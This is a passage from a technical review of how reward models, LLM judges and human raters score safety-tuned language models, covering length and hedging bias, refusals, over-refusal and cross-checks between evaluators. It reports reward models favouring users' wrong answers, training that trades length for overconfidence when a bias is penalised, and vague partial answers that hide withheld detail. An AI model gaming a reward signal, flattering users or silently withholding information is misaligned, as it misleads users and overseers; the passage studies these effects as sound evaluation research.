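Results from mathematics may not apply to refusals, because refusals are short and contain little to get right or wrong. A direct test is to score a short refusal against a longer one that adds sentences but no information, for example by saying in several ways that the model cannot help.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* tests whether its model's long, explanatory refusals earned good safety scores merely because they were long. The researchers paired each harmful prompt with a terse refusal and a padded, content-free one, and an LLM judge rated both for harmfulness from 1 (safest) to 5. Both kinds of refusal scored 1, so padding gave no advantage.

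The test could hardly have detected a reward for length, because the terse refusals already had the best possible score and padding could only have worsened it. The researchers also examined 998 refusals that their models had written, and 96.3% of these received the safest rating. Longer refusals had slightly worse ratings (a correlation of 0.208), which also gives no sign of a reward for length. Both results come from a judge of harmfulness, and a reward model could score the same refusals quite differently. Its scores have no fixed maximum, so padding could still raise them.

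A study that uses a reward model should compare a terse refusal and a padded one with a third, as long as the padded one, that explains the problem and offers a safe alternative. The score gap between the terse and padded refusals measures the effect of length, and the gap between the padded and explanatory refusals measures the effect of content. If only the second gap is large, explanatory refusals probably win more often because of what they say, which people may also value.

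The same three refusals are also worth scoring on harmless prompts, alongside a useful answer. If padding raises a refusal's score above that of a useful answer to the question about killing weeds, the reward model will miss some of the over-refusal the study is meant to detect.

### Warnings, doubt and disagreement

Safety tuning can also make a model more cautious without making it refuse, for example by warning that a method is risky or saying that it is unsure. Fein and colleagues tested the effect of expressing uncertainty by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. Adding this to correct answers reduced the five reward models' accuracy at scoring them above incorrect ones by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model and 30.6 points for the smallest Skywork model.

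The penalty for hedging often outweighed correctness. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the Skywork Llama model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct incorrect one only 26.5% of the time. If safety tuning makes a model hedge, this reward model will score it lower even where its answers are still right. Expressions of doubt differ from warnings to see a doctor, though, so researchers should test the actual warnings their tuned model produces.

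A tuned model may also disagree with its user more often, for instance by rejecting the premise that a potato in the exhaust pipe reduces pollution. Reward models can penalise this too. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added an incorrect suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. A study whose prompts contain false or dangerous premises should include pairs of responses in which one accepts the premise and the other corrects it.

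### Writing style and social bias

The safe responses in a tuning dataset often come from another language model, as in the study by Bianchi and colleagues. The tuned model may learn some of that model's style along with its refusals. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward scores vary with such styles. For 4,800 responses, they measured how likely each of ten language models was to produce the text, compared with the other nine, and correlated this measure with the reward scores.

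The average correlation was only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some of the language models. The researchers roughly estimate that the style of one of those language models accounts for 4 to 16% of the variation in score ranks. We can't tell from this which way a particular study's win rate would move. Researchers can check for style bias by having a third model paraphrase both sets of responses and seeing whether the win rate changes, though paraphrasing can also alter quality.

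A reward model's social biases matter if tuning changes how a language model writes about groups of people. A tuned model might replace "he" with "they" for an unnamed engineer, and a reward model that favours the stereotype would give the new wording a lower score. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared social bias with general performance in 24 reward models. Higher scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated with better avoidance of stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation for gender was −0.37, which could be chance with only 24 models, but it does not support the idea that better reward models are less sexist.

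An average score can hide opposing biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined five strong reward models and found that the leading ones favoured sentences that went against stereotypes of race and religion, but favoured stereotypes of gender and profession. These biases partly cancelled out, so a combined score near zero did not mean that a model was neutral. Matched pairs for checking this are easy to make: one dataset in the study takes a sentence about an occupation and changes only the pronoun, with 240 pairs for each comparison of male, female and neutral forms.

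### Templates and natural responses

Two careful tests of the same reward model can disagree. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how language models report a document that makes a false or offensive claim. A faithful response reports the claim as the document states it, while an unfaithful one changes it without telling the reader, for example by softening or reversing it. The researchers examined whether the reward model from Tulu 3, an openly released training project, favours one kind of response over the other.

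The first test used responses written from templates, which kept length, tone and fluency the same within each pair. The faithful response scored higher in 78.6% of 772 pairs on safety topics. The second test used responses written by language models. In that test, the unfaithful responses scored 0.071 points higher on average, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.49).

Zahraei and colleagues attribute the conflict to the quality of the unfaithful responses. Those from the templates were crude, while the natural ones were fluent, well-organised corrections that the reward model scored highly for their writing. When the researchers scored natural responses from successive stages of training, the unfaithful ones scored higher on average at all ten stages for one model and all eight for another. For the first model, the difference was significant at only four stages.

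Both tests are valid, but they measure different things. The templates show whether the reward model responds to faithfulness when everything else is equal, while the natural pairs show whether faithful responses win in practice, when they also differ in other features. A safety study calculates its win rate from natural responses, so it needs the natural pairs to predict a distortion and the templates to explain it.

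For apologies, researchers can get natural pairs by sampling several responses to each prompt from the tuned model and pairing those that apologise with those that don't. If these pairs give a different result from the edited copies, some other difference between the responses is probably the cause, and reading twenty or thirty pairs may reveal it.

Averages within a test need the same care. The 78.6% combines 93.9% on statements of direct social bias with exactly 50% on health and safety misinformation. The overall figure would be badly misleading in a study of medical prompts.

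The wording of the prompt can also change a reward model's scores. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested whether INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, one of the strongest models on *RewardBench*, scores acceptable behaviour above unacceptable behaviour in everyday moral situations. With a fixed question as the prompt, it was right on 39.4% of properly matched pairs, which is worse than guessing. When an explicit instruction replaced the question, it was right on 99.6%. A bias test should therefore use the same prompts, in the same format, as the study that relies on the reward model.

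### A length-adjusted win rate

If the two models' responses differ in length, a study can estimate what the win rate would be if they did not. The usual tool is logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no result from one or more measurements. Here the result is whether the tuned model wins, and the measurement is the difference in length:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × d

In this formula, p is the chance that the tuned model wins a prompt, and d is the length of its response minus the length of the reference model's, in hundreds of words. The slope b describes how quickly the chance of winning changes with length. The length-adjusted win rate is the value of p when d is zero, which is 1/(1 + exp(−a)).

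An invented example with only two length differences keeps the arithmetic short:

| Tuned model's response | Prompts | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words shorter | 160 | 64 | 40% |
| 100 words longer | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| All prompts | 200 | 90 | 45% |

For a win rate of 40%, log(p / (1 − p)) is −0.41, and for 65% it is 0.62. The first row has d = −1 and the second has d = 1, so a is halfway between the two values, at 0.11, and b is 0.51. The length-adjusted win rate is 1/(1 + exp(−0.11)), or about 53%. The raw win rate of 45% suggests that safety tuning made the responses worse, but the adjusted rate suggests that tuning made them slightly better.

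Neither conclusion is secure, because both 95% intervals include 50%. The interval runs from 38% to 52% for the raw win rate and from 44% to 61% for the adjusted one, which is wider because the regression also has to estimate the slope. The adjusted figure of 53% also depends on an assumption, since no pair in the example had responses of equal length and the figure is therefore a prediction about pairs that nobody observed. Real data contain many different lengths, but researchers should still check that a good number of pairs have a length difference close to zero.

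The regression can include other features, such as whether each response apologises, much as Revel and colleagues did for the OpenAssistant model's scores. Each extra feature needs more data, particularly if it usually appears with another.

### When the adjustment removes real quality

The regression cannot show why shorter responses lose, because two different causes could produce the same table of wins. In the example, the reward model may simply favour long responses, in which case 53% is the better estimate. But safety tuning may have made the language model leave out useful steps. The shorter responses would then be worse, and the adjustment would hide the damage the study is meant to detect.

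Refusals make the problem worse. Suppose a study has 100 borderline prompts. On 50 of them, the tuned model gives a 20-word refusal where the reference model gives a 120-word answer, and the tuned model wins only 5. On the other 50, both models give answers of equal length and each wins half. The tuned model's raw win rate is 30%. Its length-adjusted win rate is exactly 50%, which hides an obvious case of over-refusal, because the regression attributes every extra loss to the 100-word difference in length.

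Length adjustment is safest on ordinary prompts that both models answer. On harmful and borderline prompts, a difference in length often means that one model refused, and a regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of refusal if the two always occur together. A study that adjusts for length should also publish the raw win rate, so that readers can see how much the adjustment changed the result.

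Matched pairs give a better estimate of the bias. Suppose padding responses with 100 empty words raises their scores by 0.2 points on average. If a tuned model's answer is 100 words shorter than the reference model's and scores 0.5 points lower, length accounts for 0.2 points of the gap, and the other 0.3 remain. The tuned model still loses on that prompt, as it should if its answer left something out. Researchers can make this correction for every prompt and recount the wins.

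This method assumes that padding changes only the length of a response. But empty sentences can also make a response worse, and a reward model should then lower its score. A fall in score after padding is therefore weaker evidence of bias than a rise.

### Correcting one bias at a time

A reward model with open weights also allows a correction inside the model itself. Fein and colleagues collected the model's internal state at the end of many long correct answers and many concise ones. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gives a direction that represents length. To remove it from a new response, they subtracted the part of the internal state that lies along that direction:

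corrected state = state − (state · direction) × direction

The dot stands for the scalar product, and the direction has length 1. The reward model then calculates its score from the corrected state, without retraining.

With this correction, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model's accuracy on long correct answers rose from 71.0% to 81.4%, while its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. The AllenAI model improved from 56.2% to 75.5%. Average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar correction almost eliminated the average penalty for hedging.

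The method did not make a weak reward model accurate. The OpenAssistant model's score on long correct answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because without its preference for length it could barely recognise a correct answer. The method also failed to correct the bias towards agreeing with the user, since it could not reduce approval of users' wrong answers without side effects, such as less approval of their right ones. Fein and colleagues didn't try to remove the preference for particular writing styles, which they suspect is too closely tied to content for such a simple method.

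Removing one bias can also make others matter more. Members of the same group examined this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small Llama chat model against the Skywork Llama reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty was the cause.

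After a reward model is corrected to stop favouring length, training can still raise the score through another feature that the model favours, such as a confident tone. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to tell the two apart.

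A length adjustment is less risky when a study uses it only to score finished responses, but the risk returns if developers use the adjusted score to choose between models. A team that trains a model on each of fifty versions of its safety data and keeps the one with the best length-adjusted win rate is weakly optimising against that score, and may choose the most overconfident model of the fifty. Before accepting that model, the team should compare it with the reference model on confidence, agreement with users and factual accuracy.

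## What human raters judge differently

Reward models can be checked against people's own choices, and the two often differ on refusals. People usually dislike a refusal whatever the reason, while several popular reward models score a flat refusal highest when the request has a malicious motive. A tuned model's win rate on such prompts can therefore rise while its users become less satisfied. The disagreement doesn't show which evaluator is right, because the person who wants an answer is not always the best judge of whether a model should give it.

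### How people rated five kinds of response

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) directly compared human ratings with reward model scores. The study collected 3,840 ratings of chatbot responses from 480 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. (This is not the Zheng who led the MT-Bench study.)

The researchers paired each harmless-looking query with two motives. For example, the person asking about household chemical experiments was either a science teacher planning a class or someone who wanted to cause dangerous reactions. Participants read the query and one motive, imagined themselves as that person, and rated the response on several 7-point scales.

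GPT-4o wrote five responses to each query in advance. Three of the response types, all refusals, came from Wester and colleagues' *As an AI Language Model, I Cannot* (2024), an earlier study of how people react to different styles of denial. The table gives the average ratings, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Response | What it does | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
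|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers completely, with specific detail | 5.52 | 5.96 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without actionable detail | 4.11 | 5.34 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers safer, related information | 2.78 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaboration | 2.07 | 3.60 | 5.15 |

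Compared with full compliance, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.41, which is 59% less. On the other measures, the negative effect of partial compliance was 59 to 84% smaller than that of a direct refusal. Giving a reason or offering an alternative also helped, but much less than partial compliance did.

Participants may have rated partial compliance highly partly because they did not notice what was missing. These responses were deliberately vague and never mentioned that the chatbot was withholding anything, yet participants rated them slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason (4.41 against 4.25). A developer who cares about honesty may not want to train a model to respond this way, even if users rate it well. The study did not test responses that openly admit to leaving out detail, which might score differently.

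### Why user preference is not a safety standard

Half of the participants received full answers when their motive was benign and one of the other four responses when it was malicious. For the other half, the researchers reversed this. The next table separates the ratings by motive. These averages also come from adding up the published regression coefficients, assuming the two halves were equal in size.

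| Response | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Appropriateness, benign motive | Appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Participants were asked to rate appropriateness by weighing helpfulness against potential harm, given their motive. Even so, people with a malicious motive rated full compliance as more appropriate (5.8) than any kind of refusal. Participants did take some account of motive, since they were more forgiving of a direct refusal when their motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues report the opposite, that refusals annoyed people with malicious motives more, but they rely on individual regression coefficients that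 cannot be uniquely estimated with this design. The response and the motive together determine which half of the study a participant was in, so many different sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, and all of them give the same averages.

The participants did not necessarily approve of crime. The researchers had screened every response for harmful content and could not confirm that people stayed in their assigned roles. A full answer to the question about household chemicals would probably suit a classroom. But a safety study that relied only on ratings like these would treat every refusal as a loss of quality and give the highest score to a model that helped everyone.

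### How reward models ranked the same responses

Zheng and colleagues then scored the five kinds of response with six evaluators, all of which they call reward models. Five return a number directly: two Skywork models (based on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B), two QRM models with the same bases, and a 13-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 2.5 project. The sixth is GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, which scored responses from −3 to +3. Each query appeared with no motive, a benign motive and a malicious motive.

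On the harmless-looking queries, most of the automated evaluators ranked full and partial compliance highest when the motive was benign, much as people did. When the motive was malicious, they ranked direct and explained refusals highest. People ranked full compliance first, partial compliance second and direct refusal last regardless of motive.

The researchers also used 440 queries from CASE-Bench, a test set of requests that look harmful but can be innocent in context. The evaluators disagreed on these queries. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and the Tulu model ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. This preference is not apparent from QRM-Gemma's safety score of 95.8 on *RewardBench 2*, where the correct response is always a refusal.

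Reward models often scored partial compliance lowest among the four responses that fall short of full compliance, although people had ranked it highest. The paper reports this for all conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the high scores partial compliance received when the motive was benign. The conflict with people's preferences is clearest when the motive was malicious.

People would probably prefer a safety-tuned model that partially complies with borderline requests to one that flatly refuses them, but several of these reward models could give the refusing model a higher win rate. Test prompts rarely state a motive, so the reward model's ranking depends on how suspicious the wording looks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such rewards partly explain why the nine language models they tested rarely partially complied. Language models' behavior may also influence reward models, because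 responses that language models seldom write will be rare in the preference data that reward models learn from.

### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Users of Chatbot Arena compare answers to their own requests and can declare a tie, whereas participants in an experiment have no real need for the answer. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) took 49,938 of these Arena comparisons and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. A classifier with 88% accuracy separated ethical refusals, made because a request is harmful or improper, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as lacking access to current news.

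| Response (% wins / losses / ties) | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as with users, but that ratio overstates the disagreement because users declared far more ties. If each tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals score about 29% with users, 41% with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. The gap with users then shrinks from 23 points to 12 for GPT-4o and from 19 to 6 for Llama.

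Users and the model judges still differ on ethical refusals. On the same half-win basis, technical refusals score about 36% with users, 34% with GPT-4o and 29% with Llama, so the judges did not score refusals in general higher than users did. Users preferred technical refusals to ethical ones, whereas both judges scored ethical refusals higher. The pattern held when Pasch adjusted for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of competing response. An ethical refusal then lowered the chance of a win by 32 points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. Pasch suspects that the judges' own safety training raises their scores for ethical refusals, but the study has no direct evidence of the cause.

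Many of the refusals that users voted against were probably unnecessary. In a companion paper on the users' votes alone, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 30% of the prompts that received ethical refusals. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the others, so users were a little more tolerant when a refusal had a clear reason. Longer ethical refusals also did better, but users may have valued either the extra length or the explanations that came with it. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against normal answers.

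Votes record which responses users preferred, but may not predict what users do next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch's comparison makes no causal adjustment, and measures behaviour instead. Language models sample their responses, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt in one conversation and answers a nearly identical prompt in another. Kireyev used this random variation to estimate how a refusal affects the chance that the user sends another message. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, a refusal lowered that chance by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Whether a user continues the conversation doesn't measure response quality either, since a user who leaves after a refusal may have made a fair request or wanted help with a crime.

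### Pairs that split human annotators

A majority label can hide a lot of disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recovered the individual labels behind two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Even after the researchers excluded slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

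Mistakes caused some of these splits, but differences in taste caused more. When the researchers read samples of split pairs, they attributed about 40% at least partly to how long or detailed the response was. In 20% of the MultiPref sample, the annotators disagreed about which of two refusals was better, and in 5% about whether to comply or refuse. In one of the comply-or-refuse cases, the prompt asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response declined, and the other called it a fascinating question and answered. HelpSteer2 had no splits between two refusals, perhaps because fewer of its prompts invite a refusal.

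An ideal evaluator would give split pairs nearly equal scores. The table compares the four kinds of pair. The reward gap is the average difference between the two scores from a reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings. The last two columns show how often an LLM judge picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Kind of pair | Reward gap | Judge picks a winner, MultiPref | Judge picks a winner, HelpSteer2 |
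|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Annotators agreed on a tie | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Annotators split | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Annotators split strongly | 1.34 | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps for split pairs as similar to those for agreed pairs. That slightly overstates the similarity for this reward model, whose gap of 1.22 for split pairs is about halfway between its gaps for agreed winners and agreed ties. But the gap should shrink when annotators disagree more strongly, and it grew instead.

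A small gap also doesn't help find the split pairs. The usual measure of such a test is the chance that a random strongly split pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed one, where guessing gives 0.5. That chance was 0.49 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 and 0.40 for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a large reward model from Nvidia. Reward models that the researchers trained to predict a range of opinions instead of a single score did somewhat better, at 0.58 to 0.65.

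The Skywork model was overconfident about ties as well. When most annotators called two responses equal, the difference in the model's scores implied, on average, a 76% chance that a person would prefer one of them. When annotators agreed on a winner, the average was only slightly higher, at 84%. Counting predicted preferences from 45% to 55% as ties would therefore miss many pairs that people consider equal.

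Recalibration can correct part of this. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrated Skywork-Gemma and the first Beaver reward model by sorting each model's predicted probabilities that one response would be preferred to the other into bins, then replacing each prediction with the share of labels in its bin that favoured the corresponding response. For example, if people chose the higher-scoring response in only 65% of the pairs where the model predicted about 80%, the new prediction is 65%. This makes the probabilities more accurate on average, but pairs in the same bin still get the same prediction whether raters agreed or were split on them.

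LLM judges also had firm preferences where people were divided. For split pairs on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a judge chose the response with a given feature:

| Feature of the response | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, against a refusal | 68% | 18% | 13% |
| Refusal that encourages professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Refusal that suggests a solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
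| Refusal that criticises the user's request or values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Refusal that states a complete inability to comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

The preference for compliance is consistent with Pasch, where refusals lost more often than they won with the judges as well as with users, though by a smaller margin with the judges. The preference for refusals that criticise the user is more surprising, because Pasch suggests that moralising is one reason users dislike ethical refusals.

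The same problem affects published benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used one of their new reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, which uses an LLM judge to compare models on real users' requests. On 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. A safety-tuned model that refused those prompts would lose all 21, although people would probably have disagreed about which response was better.

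### Llama 2's calibration test

Some of the best-known evidence for reward models comes from *Llama 2* (2023). Meta asked three annotators to rate responses to helpfulness and safety prompts on a 7-point scale, and compared the ratings with the scores from its own reward models. The scores were well calibrated overall, meaning that responses with higher scores also had higher human ratings. Meta concluded that a single score could measure quality, even though the reward models were trained only to rank pairs of responses.

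Meta had advantages that a researcher with a downloaded reward model lacks. It built its reward models to train these same chat models and updated them as the chat models changed. It also had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so neither score combined the two. The annotators presumably shared Meta's idea of a good refusal. A downloaded reward model may have been trained on the judgments of people with quite different ideas, and its training data may not have included responses like the tuned model's.

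A calibration test can also miss a reward model's bias toward one of two language models, because it averages over all their responses. Suppose annotators give an average rating of 5 to the responses that a reward model scores at 2. Half of these come from a tuned model and have an average rating of 6, and half come from the reference model and have an average rating of 4. The overall average looks right, but the reward model gives both sets the same score even though annotators clearly prefer the tuned model's responses. Researchers who repeat Meta's test should therefore plot each language model's responses separately.

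Meta warned that its reward models might favour its own chat model, so it used GPT-4 as a judge in addition to checking calibration. GPT-4 gave the latest version a smaller advantage over ChatGPT than the reward models did, though still a win rate above 60%. In the human evaluation of helpfulness, the largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, which is a win rate of about 52% if each tie counts as half a win. The human evaluation used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Human and GPT-4 ratings also differed on the size of Beaver's gain in helpfulness, but in that case the human ratings showed the larger gain.

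Meta also scored responses with a more general reward model, trained on public preference data, to check whether its own reward scores were drifting from human preferences. It found no sign that they were. Outside researchers can easily repeat this check.

### What human evaluation misses

Human evaluations tend to be small because they are expensive. Bianchi and colleagues' blind comparison used 50 prompts from each dataset. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), a study of safety training for small language models, had four experienced annotators rate responses to 30 prompts per model. With 30 prompts, the 95% interval around a win rate of 50% is about ±18 points. Extra annotators make each label more reliable, but they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing so few prompts. The 2026 study also describes its rating scale as starting at 1 in one place and at 0 in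 another, so it is unclear what the lowest score meant.

*Llama 2* used a large human evaluation, with about 4,000 prompts and three raters per prompt, but the prompts included no coding or reasoning, and raters judged only the final response in a conversation. Raters agreed least when the two models were about equally good (0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.55 when one model was clearly better). A tuned model and its reference model are often close on ordinary prompts, so rater agreement in a safety study is likely to be at the low end of this range.

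Some researchers label the data themselves. Pasch labeled the 3,500 responses that trained the refusal classifier, arguing that crowd workers are less reliable on subtle categories. That may be true, and researchers know their own definitions best, but they also know which result they hope for. Having outside annotators label even a few hundred of the same responses, without knowing the hypothesis, would show how much this affects the labels.

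Non-experts often can't tell whether an answer is true. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, although they liked genuine answers best. Explaining the refusal raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. Suppose safety tuning trains a model to respond "I don't know" when asked for a safe dose of a medicine, while the reference model makes one up. Many raters would prefer the made-up dose, and a reward model trained on their ratings might score it higher too. Judging partial compliance also takes expertise, because a rater has to know which missing detail would have made the answer dangerous.

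People can also disagree because the same answer affects them differently. One query in *Let Them Down Easy!* asks for the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone. A user who has lost family messages wants full instructions, and so does one who plans to expose somebody else's private conversations. The owner of those conversations would want the chatbot to refuse the second user, but the owner never sees the response and has no vote in Chatbot Arena. A policy expert has to choose one response for everyone who sends the question. The expert would consider how many of them mean harm, how much the answer adds to what a quick search would find, and how bad the worst outcome could be. The expert might reasonably choose full instructions here but a refusal for another request that most users would also want answered. Before recruiting raters, researchers should decide whose judgements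 the study needs, and they should tell the raters whose position to take.

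## Checking whether another evaluator changes the conclusion

Two reward models can score the same responses and produce opposite headlines. In this invented example, a study has 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary ones, and the percentages are the tuned model's win rates:

| Evaluator | Harmful prompts | Ordinary prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on mixed preferences | 80% | 46% | 63% |
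| Reward model trained on helpfulness alone | 25% | 46% | 35.5% |

A study could report that safety tuning improved the responses if it used only the first reward model, or that tuning badly damaged them if it used only the second. This difference comes entirely from the harmful prompts, where the tuned model mostly refuses and the reference model mostly complies. A helpfulness model should score those refusals lower than the compliant responses, while a model trained on mixed preferences may well score them higher.

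Most of the contradiction disappears when the results are separated by kind of prompt. The two reward models measure different things on harmful prompts, so their disagreement there is expected. They should measure roughly the same thing on ordinary prompts, and both give 46%. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 36% to 56%, so neither result shows a decline. A second evaluator is most informative on ordinary prompts, because a disagreement there means at least one evaluator is wrong.

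Equal win rates don't prove that two evaluators agree, though. Each reward model picked the tuned model on 46 ordinary prompts, but not necessarily the same 46. If the two sets didn't overlap at all, the evaluators would disagree on 92 of the 100 prompts. Researchers should therefore count the prompts on which the verdicts match, as well as comparing the totals.

### A cross-check that kept every sign

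Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, checked their evaluator against people and against a second evaluator. Their method, TUSA, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. A tiny supervisor with about 4 million parameters can reject words as the model writes them, but TUSA uses it only when it is relatively confident and the word carries a lot of information ("trafficking", for example, but not "the"). They mainly compare TUSA with MARA, an earlier system in which the same supervisor checks every word.

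The study scored responses with version 1.0 of the Beaver reward model and cost model, which Dai and colleagues trained on separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels. This reward model has the lowest overall score in the original *RewardBench* table, so it needed validation. People labelled 100 responses on both criteria, and the researchers measured how often each evaluator agreed with them:

| Evaluator | Agreement on helpfulness | Agreement on harmlessness |
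|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 89% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | not tested | 82% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the Beaver models rival and sometimes beat much larger judges. But the gaps between Beaver and GPT-4o are two responses on helpfulness and four on harmlessness. Neither gap could be statistically significant, even if those were the only responses on which the two evaluators differed. In addition, the annotators were researchers at the same institution who knew the study's aims.

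If 80% of the responses were helpful, an evaluator that called everything helpful would have a simple agreement rate of 80%, so a study should publish the label counts too. The rate also doesn't show whether the 19 disagreements on helpfulness favoured TUSA or one of the alternatives.

The second check repeated one of the comparisons with GPT-4 as the evaluator. The table gives TUSA's net win rates against MARA on 199 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset from the group that made Beaver. The language model was Mistral-7B-v0.1.

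| Criterion | Beaver-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +36.2% | +25.8% |
| Harmlessness | −5.5% | −2.0% |
| Preference | +15.6% | +17.6% |

All three results had the same sign under both evaluators. With each, TUSA was clearly more helpful and showed a small loss of harmlessness that could be due to chance, since the interval is about ±14 points. The size of the helpfulness gain changed most, with the win rate falling from 68% to 63% when ties count as half wins.

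In the preference comparison, TUSA wins a prompt only if it scores better on both criteria and loses only if it scores worse on both. Every other result is a tie. Unless an evaluator declares ties on single criteria, the net preference rate is the average of the net win rates on the two criteria. If each criterion counts as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average is +1 when both are wins, −1 when both are losses and 0 otherwise, which is how the rule scores the prompt. For Beaver the average is about 15.3%, and a single tie explains the difference from the net preference rate of 15.6%. Zhu and colleagues say a high rate reflects a real improvement on both criteria, but a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a loss of safety under this rule, as it does here.

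The same average for GPT-4 is 11.9%, well below the reported 17.6%. Either GPT-4 declared a tie on one criterion for at least 11% of the prompts, or the researchers calculated GPT-4's preference figure differently. The two preference figures may be close partly because of how the evaluators handle ties.

The result checked with GPT-4 was also one that another evaluator was unlikely to reverse, because it was TUSA's largest preference gain over MARA in the study's 45 comparisons on safety prompts. On the same prompt set, TUSA's helpfulness gain over MARA was 6.0% with Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 3.0% with each of two Llama models. A ten-point shift like the one found with GPT-4 would turn all three gains into losses. Researchers who can run only a few cross-checks should run them on close results like these.

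### When the ranking of methods changes

A change of evaluator can undermine a study's conclusions more when the study ranks several methods. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of making a model both helpful and harmless. Two, Reward Soup and the Safe-RLHF method of Dai and colleagues, use reinforcement learning against reward models. The other three, BFPO, DPO-safe-first and the study's own Preference Vector, train directly on preference pairs using forms of direct preference optimisation (DPO).

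To make a preference vector for helpfulness, the researchers train one copy of a model to prefer the more helpful responses and another to prefer the less helpful ones. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's and add the difference to an ordinary model. They do the same for harmlessness.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B, with each method's rank in brackets. The Beaver columns come from the unified reward and cost models, with the sign of the cost reversed so that higher is better. GPT-4o rated responses from 1 to 10.

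| Method | Helpfulness, Beaver | Helpfulness, GPT-4o | Harmlessness, Beaver | Harmlessness, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Vector | 1.385 (1) | 5.637 (1) | 3.585 (3) | 7.892 (2) |
| BFPO | 1.010 (2) | 5.243 (5) | −1.582 (5) | 5.662 (5) |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.936 (3) | 5.360 (3) | 5.041 (1) | 7.483 (3) |
| DPO-safe-first | 0.893 (4) | 5.343 (4) | −0.168 (4) | 6.368 (4) |
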